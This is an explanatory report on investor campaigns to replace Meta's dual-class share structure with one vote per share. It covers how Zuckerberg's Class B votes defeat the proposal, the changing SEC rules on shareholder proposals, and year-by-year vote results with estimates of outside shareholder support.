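# Shareholder campaigns to end Meta's dual-class share structure and how the votes went

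## How do Meta's two classes of shares decide a vote?

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, has a dual-class structure, meaning it has two classes of common stock with different numbers of votes. Each Class A share has one vote and trades on Nasdaq. Each Class B share has ten votes and does not trade on any exchange. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns almost all the Class B shares, so he has about 61% of the votes while owning about 13% of the company.

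Nearly every year since the mid-2010s, shareholders have voted on a proposal to ask the board to move to one vote per share (the recapitalization proposal). Zuckerberg's votes have defeated it each time. Estimates from the published counts suggest that in recent years most of the outside shareholders who voted (everyone except Zuckerberg and the entities he controls) supported it. In October 2026, with Meta spending heavily on artificial intelligence, he approved a third class of stock, Class C, which will have no votes.

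### What a vote is for

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who oversee its management. Some major decisions also need shareholders' approval, including changes to the charter, the document that sets how many votes each class of share has. Most shareholders vote by proxy, meaning they instruct someone else to cast their votes at the meeting. Before the meeting, the company sends them a proxy statement that lists the items up for a vote and the board's recommendation on each.

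Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), which reports the results of the May 2025 annual meeting, lists fourteen items, not all of them binding. The election of fifteen directors and the approval of a new equity incentive plan had direct effect. Two votes on executive pay were explicitly non-binding, and the last nine items were shareholder proposals.

Even the election of directors leaves shareholders little to decide. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) named twelve nominees for the May 2026 meeting, and the twelve with the most "for" votes would win. Withholding a vote from a nominee had no effect on the outcome.

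Class A and Class B holders vote together on all these matters, and Meta publishes one total for each item with no breakdown by class. Readers can therefore only estimate how outside shareholders voted.

### Ten votes against one

Meta had 2,171.1 million Class A shares and 343.2 million Class B shares in May 2025, according to the *Proxy Paper* (2025) from Glass Lewis, one of the two main firms that advise institutional investors on how to vote. Each Class A share carried one vote and each Class B share carried ten, giving Class A 2,171 million votes and Class B 3,432 million. Class B therefore had about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the shares. If every Class A holder had voted the same way, they would have reached 39%.

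Glass Lewis put Zuckerberg's economic stake, his part of the company's value, at 13.63%. That is roughly 343 million shares, or nearly all of Class B. The proportions have hardly changed since, and Class B had 60.9% of the votes based on share counts for April 2026.

His share of the votes cast at a meeting is greater than 61%, because many Class A holders do not vote. In May 2025, Meta counted 1,769.7 million Class A shares as present or represented, about four fifths of the class, and practically every Class B share. It also recorded 204.8 million broker non-votes, which come from shares whose owners had given their brokers no instructions. These counted towards the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting) but not for or against a shareholder proposal. The last row of the table assumes that they all came from Class A shares, which seems safe given who holds Class B.

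| May 2025 | Class A | Class B | Class B's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding | 2,171 million | 343 million | 13.6% |
| Votes those shares carry | 2,171 million | 3,432 million | 61.3% |
| Votes present at the meeting | 1,770 million | 3,429 million | 66.0% |
| Votes present, less broker non-votes | 1,565 million | 3,429 million | 68.7% |

So a proposal at that meeting could get at most about 31% of the votes if all the Class B holders opposed it. The recapitalization proposal got about 26%.

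### What happens when someone sells a Class B share

Facebook created the two classes before it went public in 2012. It said in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) that it did so to stay focused on a long-term vision. In its 2012 prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, Facebook warned buyers of Class A shares that concentrated control "will limit or preclude your ability to influence corporate matters" and that the structure might deter potential acquirers and lower the price of their shares. Zuckerberg could vote in his own interests as a shareholder, although as a director and officer he owed shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in good faith in what he reasonably believed to be their interests.

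A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder transfers it, with exceptions for some transfers made for estate planning or charity. If Zuckerberg sells one share, he gives up ten votes and the buyer gets one. When other Class B holders sell, the remaining Class B holders end up with a larger part of the total vote. Facebook pointed this out in 2012 and gave Zuckerberg as its example of someone who could keep a majority this way for a long time.

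Mark Zuckerberg had 28.4% of the shares and 56.9% of the votes in the company's first listing document, according to IR Impact's *Facebook keeps shareholders at bay*. Some of that control came from agreements under which he voted other people's shares. By October 2026, his stake had fallen to about 13%, while his share of the votes had risen to about 61%, Gioino (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*.

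Facebook told investors that Class B would keep a majority of the votes as long as it made up at least 9.1% of all shares. That is one share in eleven, because one Class B share has as many votes as ten Class A shares. On the May 2025 counts, the threshold was about 229 million Class B shares. The holders could have sold about 115 million, a third of the class, before losing their majority, although share buybacks and new issues also change the threshold.

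Crossing it would not hand the company to the outside shareholders at once. Under the charter and bylaws in the 2012 prospectus, several defenses take effect only when Class B loses its majority:

- Certain changes to the charter or bylaws then need two thirds of the combined vote.
- Directors serve staggered three-year terms, and shareholders can remove them only for cause.
- Shareholders can act only at a meeting. While Class B has its majority, they can also act by written consent, a signed approval without a meeting, which is how Zuckerberg approved the Class C share.

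### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder can put a proposal to all the others at the company's expense under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. According to Glass Lewis' summary, a shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. At Meta's market value in the Glass Lewis report, about $1.48 trillion, four shares were worth more than $2,000.

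The company must then include the proposal in its proxy materials unless one of the rule's grounds for exclusion applies. One such ground is that a repeated proposal won too little support before, with the required share rising to 25% of the votes. Meta prints the proposal and the proponent's supporting statement as received, followed by the board's reply. In 2026 the board recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals, including the one on the dual-class structure.

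The proponent or a representative has to present the proposal at the meeting. It passes if more votes are cast for it than against it, with each Class B share carrying ten votes. Abstentions and broker non-votes have no effect. If a shareholder signs a proxy card but gives no instructions, Meta votes those shares as the board recommends, so some of the "against" votes from outside shareholders may come from blank cards.

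### Why winning would not be enough

Even if the recapitalization proposal won, the vote itself would not change how many votes each share carries, because the proposal is advisory, or "precatory". The Congressional Research Service (2026) defines precatory proposals as those that recommend or request an action, as distinct from proposed amendments to the bylaws. A board can still find a large vote awkward to ignore. Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can feel pressure to take such proposals seriously even though they have no legal force.

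The proponents can only ask for a change because the number of votes per share is set in Meta's charter, and shareholders cannot start a charter amendment themselves. Meta is a Delaware corporation, and under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board must start an ordinary charter amendment by adopting a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. The amendment then generally needs a majority of all the votes outstanding, which is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast. Holders of a class also vote separately on an amendment that would adversely alter that class's powers or special rights, as cutting the Class B share from ten votes to one plainly would.

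Zuckerberg can block the amendment in both the general vote and the Class B vote, and his votes elect the board that would have to propose it. There seems to be no route under Delaware law that doesn't need his agreement. Boardroom Alpha's summary of the arguments over the proposal lists negotiation with the controlling shareholder among the necessary steps, along with changes to the charter and contracts.

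Zuckerberg could largely end the dual-class structure on his own. Each Class B share can be converted into one Class A share. If he converted all of his, he would own as much of Meta as before but have about 14% of the votes.

### Can the proposal still reach the ballot?

As of early December 2026 it can, but the SEC has stopped reviewing disputes over what belongs on the ballot and has proposed abolishing the rule.

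Under the old practice, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal first asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which gave the SEC's nonbinding view on whether the company could do so (Ballotpedia, 2026). In October 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested a new use for these letters. According to the Congressional Research Service, he expressed "high confidence" that the staff would let companies exclude advisory proposals as improper under Delaware law if a lawyer's opinion supported the request. This argument applies to Meta's recapitalization proposal because Meta is a Delaware company and the proposal is advisory.

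In November 2025 the staff stopped answering no-action requests, except those based on state law, the ground that Atkins had raised. A company could now decide for itself that it had a reasonable basis to exclude a proposal. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that this applied even if the staff had earlier refused to agree that the same or a similar proposal could be excluded. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering state-law requests too. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) quotes the staff's decision to "discontinue responding to Rule 14a-8 no-action requests entirely".

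The first step did not keep the recapitalization proposal off Meta's ballot, since the company printed it in April 2026. The second will first be tested at Meta in the 2027 season. A company that leaves a proposal out must still file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before its final proxy statement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. If Meta files in mid-April again, its reasons would be due in late January 2027. A proponent who disagreed could not appeal to SEC staff and would probably have to go to court.

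On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, saying the rule exceeds the agency's statutory authority and intrudes on state law. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, denied that the SEC was trying to silence shareholders and said that each company's home state should settle the matter. State law, and the company's governing documents where the state allowed it, would then determine whether a company had to include a proposal, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the most influence over those documents, and the proposal concerns his votes.

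Shareholders could still pay to send out their own proxy materials, and Atkins expects that more of them might. But the SEC also wants to let companies vote the proxies they hold on proposals they have left out of their materials. According to WilmerHale, a company would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it meant to vote, and offer a box that shareholders could tick to refuse. This could hardly change a result at Meta, where Class B shares decide the vote anyway. But it could make the count of outside votes a poorer measure of support for a proposal, because more of those votes would go the board's way by default. That count is most of what proponents gain from putting a proposal to a vote.

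The SEC's proposal is not final. The agency allowed 60 days for public comment after publication in the Federal Register, and Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report experts' view that litigation could challenge and pause a rescission. On 1 December, McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, was still giving investors arguments to use in urging Congress to oppose it. Under the existing rule, Meta's deadline for proposals for the 2027 annual meeting is 17 December 2026. Shareholders can instead bring a proposal under the company's bylaws, without a place in its proxy materials under Rule 14a-8, if they give notice between 27 January and 26 February 2027.

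## Who has asked for one vote per share, and how have the board and the proxy advisers answered?

NorthStar Asset Management, a small investment firm in Boston, has submitted the recapitalization proposal to Facebook and then Meta every year since 2015. A state pension fund and a much larger asset manager have joined it as co-filers. The board recommends voting against the proposal, arguing that the share structure lets the company plan for the long term. The two main proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), have both recommended voting for it, though their advice is public for only a few of those years.

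### Who files the proposal

A proposal for one vote per share first came to a vote in 2014. Facebook's proxy statement from the previous year, *DEF 14A* (2013), lists only company proposals: the election of directors, two votes on executive pay and the choice of auditor. On 22 May 2014 shareholders voted on a "change in stockholder voting", and Meta reported just over a billion votes in favor.

Meta's report of the results does not name the proponent, who may not have been NorthStar. *Proxy Season Update* (2014), from As You Sow, a non-profit that supports shareholder activism, describes a different NorthStar proposal at Facebook that spring, on whether the company's political spending matched its stated values. NorthStar says it has filed for 12 consecutive years up to 2026, which makes 2015 its first.

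In 2015 NorthStar managed about $250 million and held 50,000 Facebook shares for clients, according to Business Insider's *Why a shareholder is fighting a battle to revamp Facebook's share structure*. That was roughly one in 44,000 of Facebook's 2.2 billion or so Class A shares. The formal proponent is NorthStar's own pension plan, and NorthStar's chief executive, Julie Goodridge, was the plan's trustee.

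Goodridge told Business Insider that the proposal couldn't win a majority unless Zuckerberg voted for it, and that she didn't think he would. She filed it anyway because "if you don't talk about it, it's not going to get talked about". She also wanted the company to be accountable to shareholders on other matters, such as the diversity of its board and its environmental practices. She thought the official result understated the proposal's support, since a billion votes was a large part of what shareholders outside the controlling group could cast. She filed a similar proposal at Google.

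McRitchie (2017) wrote in *Facebook Proxy Voting Guide* that he and several others had joined NorthStar, the lead filer, in submitting that year's proposal. He compared the company to a dictatorship that "may be benevolent right now but may not be tomorrow". The Canada Pension Plan's investment board and the Teacher Retirement System of Texas were among the investors that voted for the proposal.

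The New York State Common Retirement Fund, which pays the pensions of the state's public employees, later became a co-filer. *The 2022 Facebook Resolutions*, from Investor Alliance for Human Rights, lists the fund and Rockefeller Capital Management alongside NorthStar for the 2022 meeting. Rockefeller Asset Management, the firm's investment arm, also announced its part in *Meta Platforms (Facebook)*.

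### What the proposal asks for

Shareholders who vote for the proposal ask the board to "take all practicable steps in its control" towards a plan that gives every share one vote. The words "in its control" limit the request, because the board cannot change the charter without Zuckerberg's votes.

The early versions dealt with that problem. In 2015 the proponents wanted the board to start negotiating with the Class B holders as soon as practicable and to ask them to give up their extra votes "for the common good of all shareholders". Goodridge used the same wording in 2017.

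A later version of the proposal, in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote*, replaced the negotiations with a phase-out. NorthStar wrote the text after US regulators fined Facebook in 2019, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of investors, published it. The board would have seven years, or another period it could justify, to set up "fair and appropriate mechanisms" for removing the extra votes. The proponents leave the choice of mechanism to the board and don't specify whether Zuckerberg should get anything in return.

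The Council of Institutional Investors, a US association whose members include large pension funds, wants companies with two classes of shares to adopt a sunset, a rule that ends the extra votes after seven years. The International Corporate Governance Network, another investor body, supports this and would count the time from the day a company first sells shares to the public. Facebook went public in 2012, so its extra votes would have ended in 2019 under that rule.

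NorthStar asks for less than that. If the board had agreed in 2026 and taken the full seven years, the Class B votes would have lasted until 2033, 21 years after the listing.

A sunset is a compromise between investors who want equal votes from the start and founders who want to keep control. A founder can pursue a risky plan for some years without fear of being outvoted, and then has to persuade the other owners. CII itself regards one share, one vote as a "bedrock principle", according to *Insider Shares at Tech Companies Present Governance Risk to Investors* (Minette, 2026). Mary Minette, who directs shareholder advocacy at Mercy Investment Services, argues that when founders keep control indefinitely, managers can become set in their thinking and boards can miss the need to change strategy.

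Some investors would accept unequal votes if shareholders could reconsider them periodically. The asset manager AllianceBernstein supported the proposal for this reason, according to its voting record, *Facebook, Inc* (2021). It expects a "meaningful" sunset or reauthorization rule wherever votes and ownership diverge, and it found none at Facebook. Class B could lose its majority if Zuckerberg sold enough shares, but this doesn't have to happen by any set date.

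### How the case for equal votes changed

The proponents have rewritten their supporting statement as the company has faced new controversies. In 2015 they relied mostly on principle and academic research. Goodridge argued in NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Facebook, Inc. Opposition Statement* that managers who cannot be outvoted can make bad decisions with few consequences for themselves.

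In 2016, Facebook won approval for a class of non-voting shares, although by NorthStar's calculation most Class A votes went against it. Goodridge (2017), in *Shareholder Rebuttal to Facebook, Inc. Opposition Statement Regarding Equal Voting Rights*, called the plan an obvious attempt to keep Zuckerberg in control.

After 2019, the statement became a list of scandals and their cost. It began with the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion fine against Facebook for mishandling users' personal information. It also cited a one-day fall of more than $119 billion in the company's market value in July 2018. It ended with fake news, election interference, and the complaint that management had answered shareholders with "deny, deflect, and delay".

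In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents about harm linked to the company's products. The proposal for the following meeting, published as Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Give Each Share an Equal Vote* (2021), opened with controversies that the proponents believed better governance could have avoided. The 2025 version, published in the Principles for Responsible Investment's database for investors as *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, still quoted Haugen's statement to the Senate that "there is no one currently holding Zuckerberg accountable but himself". Its list of controversies also included damage to children's mental health and two large European fines, one over privacy and one over competition.

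Child safety was central in 2026. In NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026), the firm pointed to two jury verdicts from the same week in March:

- In New Mexico, a jury returned a $375 million verdict. It found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.
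- In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta negligent in the design of its platforms and 70% responsible for the harm to a young user. The verdict was for only $6 million, but about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

NorthStar presented these as part of a pattern of governance failures. It cited a $190 million settlement in November 2025 of claims that directors had failed to oversee the company's handling of data, and losses of more than $80 billion since 2020 at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division. It also criticized Meta's spending on AI.

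Some of this evidence is loose. In the proxy statement, the proponents date more than $2 billion of regulatory fines to 2022, but their footnotes cite European decisions from 2023 and 2024. They also point to an October 2025 fall in the share price that erased $214 billion, though NorthStar conceded in its rebuttal that the shares were still up more than 18% over the past year.

It is harder for the proponents to show that equal votes would have prevented any of the harm. Outside shareholders might have made many of the same choices, since the products that led to the lawsuits were also very profitable. At the May 2026 meeting, a proposal to link executives' pay to child safety won only about 11% of the independent vote, according to figures published by Minette. Investors may have disliked that remedy, though. With equal votes, they could also have replaced directors, which would put more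 pressure on management than a vote on a single policy.

### How the board defends the structure

In 2015 the board defended the dual-class structure mainly by crediting much of Facebook's success to Zuckerberg's leadership, which it expected to remain crucial. It also argued that the structure protected managers from short-term pressure and noted that stockholders had rejected a similar proposal the year before. NorthStar replied that the rejection meant little more than that Zuckerberg had voted against the proposal.

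In its 2026 reply, Meta's board gave three main reasons for keeping the dual-class structure and concluded that a change was unnecessary and not in shareholders' interests "at this time". The board did not mention Zuckerberg's leadership or the earlier defeats.

A board committee that handles pay, nominations and governance regularly reviews the company's governance risks, including those from its share structure. Based on the committee's findings, the board still considers the structure appropriate. The board does not explain what the committee examined or what would change its mind, so shareholders have little basis for judging the review. NorthStar complained that the board had given no principled reason why 2026 was the wrong time, especially as the proposal would let directors set the timetable.

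**Long-term focus.** The board believes the dual-class structure lets Meta concentrate on its mission and build useful products, which it thinks will create the most value. NorthStar answered that Meta had handled long-term risks badly. It cited a former Meta researcher's testimony that company lawyers had told staff to withhold or delete research showing harm to children. It also cited years of internal and external warnings that Facebook's algorithms were spreading incitement against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. These examples suggest that Meta used its freedom from short-term pressure badly, but they don't show that shareholders with more votes would have looked further ahead.

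Every director except Zuckerberg is independent under SEC and Nasdaq rules, and only independent directors sit on the board's committees. They meet without management at each regular board meeting. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, has a role modeled on that of an independent chair. Several new directors have joined in the last two years. Meta also reported meeting with more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its shares.

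NorthStar objected that Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, so directors who want to stay need his support. It did not dispute that the directors met these rules. The stock exchange definition of independence is mainly about a director's ties to the company, so a director can meet it while still owing the seat to the controlling shareholder. Glass Lewis uses its own standards for independence, and in 2025 it classed 80% of Meta's fifteen directors as independent, all but Zuckerberg and two others.

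This seems to me the weakest of the three defenses, because NorthStar is asking who can remove the directors and the board answers by describing how they work.

### What the research can settle

Both sides say research supports them. The board refers to "various studies" finding that multi-class structures did not hinder performance and could support strong results, but it names none, so readers cannot check the claim.

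NorthStar named its main source, *Incentives vs. Control*, a study of US dual-class companies by Andrew Metrick of the Wharton School and his co-authors. The researchers separated the effect of how much of a company insiders own from the effect of how many votes they hold, since the two usually go together. Sales growth improved as insiders' ownership rose and worsened as their voting power rose. This is probably because insiders with a large stake lose money when they make bad decisions, while extra votes protect them from the other shareholders who lose money too.

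Since Facebook's listing, Zuckerberg has moved in the unfavorable direction on both measures, with a smaller stake and a larger share of the votes.

Goodridge also cited an Investor Responsibility Research Center study in which companies with several classes of shares did worse on average over time than companies with one vote per share. The best long-term results came from companies with a controlling shareholder but only one class of stock. If that is right, having a controlling shareholder is less of a problem than giving that shareholder far more votes than their stake would justify.

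I would not put much weight on either study in a dispute about Meta today. NorthStar gave no sample sizes or effect sizes. The summary of Metrick's work it cited dates from June 2004, eight years before Facebook went public, so the data cannot cover Facebook or the many technology companies that have listed with two share classes since. Neither finding, as NorthStar described it, concerns a company's age, although the argument for a seven-year sunset depends on founder control becoming less useful as a company ages.

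NorthStar's 2026 rebuttal referred to academic research on "perpetual" dual-class structures and the risk that they entrench management. But the article in its footnote is about how the world's largest investors penalize companies with unequal votes. That is evidence of what investors want, though it is little evidence of how such companies perform.

Meta's returns give the board some support. Its shareholders earned an average of 23.4% a year over the five years to the end of 2024, according to Glass Lewis, compared with 14.5% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Companies in the same industry averaged 22.9%, so Meta's peers shared most of that lead over the market. Meta's returns alone can't show how it would have performed under a different voting structure.

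### What the proxy advisers recommended

The proxy adviser ISS objected to Facebook's dual-class structure before the company went public. In February 2012 it said that having two classes of shares reduced shareholders' rights and made the board less accountable, according to BusinessTech's *Proxy adviser ISS slams Facebook share structure* (2012). Its analysts called the company's governance "retrograde" but doubted that investors' dislike of it would hurt the share sale.

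In 2018, ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting for the recapitalization proposal, which called for one vote per share, though they disagreed about which directors deserved support, according to Reuters Breakingviews' *Facebook has a boardroom problem*.

ISS has made other public statements relevant to the dispute, though they don't show what it advised on this proposal. McRitchie reported that in 2017 ISS gave Facebook a governance score of 10, the worst possible, and a 9 for shareholder rights. In 2019 ISS supported a separate call for an independent chair. Open MIC, an organization that works with investors on technology companies, quotes ISS in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Unchecked Power Will Be Focal Point* as writing that recent controversies had "exposed risk oversight lapses". ISS thought shareholders would benefit from the strongest form of independent oversight, which seems to conflict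 with the board's view that it already provides enough.

Glass Lewis again recommended a vote for the proposal in 2025, saying that one vote per share "generally operates as a safeguard for common shareholders". This argument is about voting rights in general, so it would apply even if Meta had no scandals and excellent returns.

| Year | ISS on the recapitalization proposal | Glass Lewis on the recapitalization proposal |
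|---|---|---|
| 2018 | For | For |
| 2025 | No public record found | For |

No comparable public record exists of either firm's advice on this proposal for the other years, including 2026. Both firms sell their research, and Glass Lewis forbids readers to distribute or summarize its reports without written consent. The public therefore learns about their advice largely from leaks, press reports and campaigners who quote the parts that help their case.

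## How did the votes go, and what did outside shareholders want?

The recapitalization proposal has won 16% to about 28% of the official vote at every annual meeting from 2014 to 2026. Among outside shareholders who voted, estimated support has been 82% to 92% since 2019. Most of them also wanted Meta to report vote results by share class and hold a yearly vote on executive pay, and fewer have withheld votes from the directors they hold responsible.

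### The results since 2014

The official percentage is the votes for the proposal divided by the total votes for and against. The last column is the same calculation with the Class B votes subtracted from the votes against.

| Year | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Official result | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,028.4 | 4,941.9 | 17.2% | at most 87% |
| 2015 | 1,152.7 | 4,891.5 | 19.1% | at most 86% |
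| 2016 | 980.8 | 5,166.2 | 16.0% | at most 68% |
| 2017 | 1,244.3 | 4,926.6 | 20.2% | at most 81% |
| 2018 | 1,285.8 | 4,740.7 | 21.3% | at most 81% |
| 2019 | 1,392.1 | 4,292.4 | 24.5% | 83.1% |
| 2020 | 1,551.9 | 4,165.2 | 27.1% | 89.3% |
| 2021 | – | – | 27.7% | 89.7% |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 1,406.8 | 3,621.5 | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| 2024 | about 1,320 | about 3,700 | 26.3% | 84% |
| 2025 | 1,286.6 | 3,701.6 | 25.8% | 82.5% |
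| 2026 | 1,312.7 | 3,647.7 | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Most of the counts come from Meta's Form 8-K filings. The official result for 2021 is from PRI's *Dual Class Capital Structure at FACEBOOK, INC*, and the outside estimates for 2021 and 2022 are from Glass Lewis. The 2024 counts are calculated from the official percentage and the votes cast on another item in the results filed by Meta (2024). The 84% figure comes from the proponents, and PRI published it with the next year's proposal.

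### Working out the 2026 estimate

*Meta AGM Results* (2026), from the newsletter Mr. CorpGov, recalculated the May 2026 results without Zuckerberg's votes. For the recapitalization proposal, the steps are:

1. Shareholders cast 1,312.7 million votes for the proposal and 3,647.7 million against, or 4,960.4 million in all. The official result was therefore 26.5%.
2. Zuckerberg's shares carried 3,418.9 million votes, going by the holdings in Meta's proxy statement. Subtracting them from the "against" side leaves 228.8 million.
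3. Outside shareholders therefore cast 1,541.5 million votes, of which 1,312.7 million, or 85.2%, were for the proposal.

If every one of those 1,541.5 million votes had gone to the proposal, the official result would have been 31.1%.

The estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. Meta doesn't publish his vote, but it counted only 1,758 million Class A shares at the meeting, so most of the "against" votes must have come from Class B. Subtracting every Class B vote present, including the few that belong to other people, changes the estimate by only about a quarter of a point.

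A more important limit is that the estimate excludes 8.3 million abstentions, 212.9 million broker non-votes and roughly 440 million Class A shares whose owners took no part. These owners may care less about voting rights than the people who did vote. But even if all of them opposed the proposal, about 60% of all Class A shares would still have supported it.

That is a majority of shares, which may not be a majority of people. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each held more than 6% of Meta in 2025, so their votes count for far more than those of thousands of small investors.

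### Why the early figures are rougher

People other than Zuckerberg once held a good deal of Class B stock. According to Fortune (2015), Class B had about 74% of the votes and Zuckerberg personally controlled 55%. The table assumes those other holders voted with him. If they didn't, outside support was lower than it appears. For 2015, subtracting only Zuckerberg's 55% puts outside support at about 67%, compared with 86% in the table.

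Meta's attendance figures also leave out some votes. In 2015, shareholders cast 489 million more votes than were carried by the shares Meta listed as present when the meeting began. The gap was the same in 2016 and 2017, and slightly larger in 2014. Meta's separate Class B count for a 2016 charter vote shows that the extra votes were Class B votes, so the table subtracts them too. Without that correction, the 2015 estimate would be 63%.

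The low figure for 2016 is harder to explain. There were about 485 million abstentions that year, probably mostly from Class B holders, since nearly every other item had a similar number. But shareholders also seem to have cast many more Class A votes against the proposal than in 2015 or 2017.

The estimates of outside support are more reliable from 2019. They rose to a peak in 2023, after Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022, then fell by almost ten points over two years. Support fell after the shares recovered, which fits the idea that some investors object less to Zuckerberg's control when they are making money. Large fund managers may also have changed their voting policies, and the vote totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

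### Why other published estimates differ

NorthStar Asset Management told shareholders in April 2026 that 88% of outside shareholders had supported the proposal in 2025. It gave no calculation, and the published counts don't produce that figure. Removing all the Class B votes that Meta counted in 2025 gives 82.5%, and reaching 88% would require removing roughly 100 million more votes against the proposal. NorthStar may have excluded other insiders, but they would have needed to hold between 4% and 5% of all Class A shares and to have voted against the proposal. The 82.5% figure looks safer.

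Glass Lewis erred in the other direction, estimating that support for the 2024 proposal among outside shareholders was 68.7%, well below the proponents' 84%. This is probably because it excluded Zuckerberg's 61% share of Meta's total voting power, when he had closer to 69% of the votes cast. Dividing the official 26.3% by the remaining 39% gives 67%, close to the firm's estimate. The firm also reported 74.8% for what was probably the 2023 vote, although its text says 2024.

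The firm's estimates for 2021 and 2022 are in line with the subtraction used here. Comparing its figures would therefore suggest that support fell from 91.6% to 68.7% in two years, but the real fall was probably about eight points.

### How close the proposal came to losing its place

The official percentage matters even when a proposal has no chance of passing, because the SEC's resubmission rule depends on it. Support in the latest vote must reach 5% if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject once in the previous five calendar years, 15% if they voted twice, and 25% if they voted three or more times. The company can keep a proposal that falls short off the ballot for three years.

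The recapitalization proposal has come up every year, so it needs 25% of the vote to keep Meta from excluding it. In 2025 it got 25.8%. If holders of about 40 million votes, about 2.5% of the outside vote, had switched sides, it would have fallen below 25% and Meta could have excluded it until 2029. The margin grew to about 73 million votes in 2026.

These thresholds are much harder to meet at a company with a controlling shareholder. Outside shareholders can supply only about 31% of the votes cast at Meta, so a proposal needs about 80% of those votes to reach 25%. Every result before 2020 was below 25%, but the threshold then was 10%. The SEC raised it to 25% in 2020, and the change applied to meetings from 2022.

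Meta has not tried to use the looser review process to keep proposals off its ballot. It filed two exclusion notices in 2025 and none in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Amazon filed seven in 2026, and none of the proposals they covered reached a vote.

### Results by share class

Outside shareholders would not need these estimates if Meta published separate vote totals for Class A and Class B shares. A proposal asking for those totals first came to a vote in 2024 and won 17.1%, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. Its support among outside shareholders was probably about 55%. In 2025, the request came from the Illinois Treasurer, the asset manager Schroders, and Wespath, which invests for the United Methodist Church's pension plans. It won 20.6% officially and about 66% among outside shareholders.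 In 2026, the figures were 20.1% and 65%.

The proponents argue that totals for each share class would let Class A holders check whether the board responds to what most of them want. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends that companies with unequal voting rights publish these totals, as PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* notes, and some companies already do. It would take Meta little work, since it produced such a count for the charter vote in 2016.

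The board has opposed the request each time it has come up since 2025. Outside shareholders support it less than they support equal votes, perhaps because some think the estimates are good enough. Class totals would still be useful because they would end the argument over NorthStar's 88% figure. Glass Lewis described the 2026 result as "near-majority support", which suggests it still uses a method that understates the outside vote.

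This proposal may be the first that Meta excludes under the resubmission rule, even though about two thirds of the outside vote favored it. It has now had three votes in five years, so it needed 25% support in 2026 to be sure of a place on the 2027 ballot, and it got 20.1%.

### Limits on Zuckerberg's other powers

Several proposals would have kept the ten-vote shares but made the board more independent of Zuckerberg. The most direct asked for an independent chair. It won at most half of the outside vote in 2017, by the same subtraction. The investment firm Trillium calculated 68% for 2019, excluding the shares of 13 executives and directors, and the published counts give the same figure. The proponents put the 2020 figure at 63% in ICCR's *Independent Board Chair*. Glass Lewis estimated 51.9% for 2021 and 54.4% for 2022.

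So a fair number of investors who wanted equal votes were content for Zuckerberg to remain chairman. Some may have thought a new chair would make little difference while Zuckerberg could still replace the board.

In 2024, the United Church of Canada Pension Plan and SHARE, a Canadian organization that works with institutional investors, filed a narrower proposal. They asked for the lead independent director to be able to put an item on the board's agenda even if Zuckerberg objected. At the time, the two men agreed on the agenda together. SHARE accepted that this was reportedly working well, but wanted the power in place before any conflict arose. SHARE estimated that almost 60% of non-insider shareholders voted for the change.

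Outside shareholders were more united on how directors should be elected. In 2019 and 2020, a proposal asked for majority voting, under which a director needs more than half the votes. Meta's published counts imply that outside support was about 83% each time. With Zuckerberg's votes included, a majority standard would rarely have removed anyone, but it would have made votes against a director more than symbolic.

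### A yearly vote on pay

Meta holds its advisory vote on executives' pay once every three years. In 2025 the company asked shareholders how often they wanted it, and 1,448.6 million votes favored holding it every year. That was about 93% of the outside vote, up from 74% in Facebook's 2019 vote on the same question. But the three-year option won because of Zuckerberg's votes, and the board kept it. The next vote on frequency is due in 2031.

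In 2026, a shareholder proposal for a yearly vote got 27.1% overall and about 87% of the outside vote, slightly better than the recapitalization proposal. According to Boardroom Alpha, the board cited shareholders' approval of the three-year schedule as a precedent. The argument is weak because only about 113 million of the 3,542 million votes for three years in 2025 came from outside shareholders.

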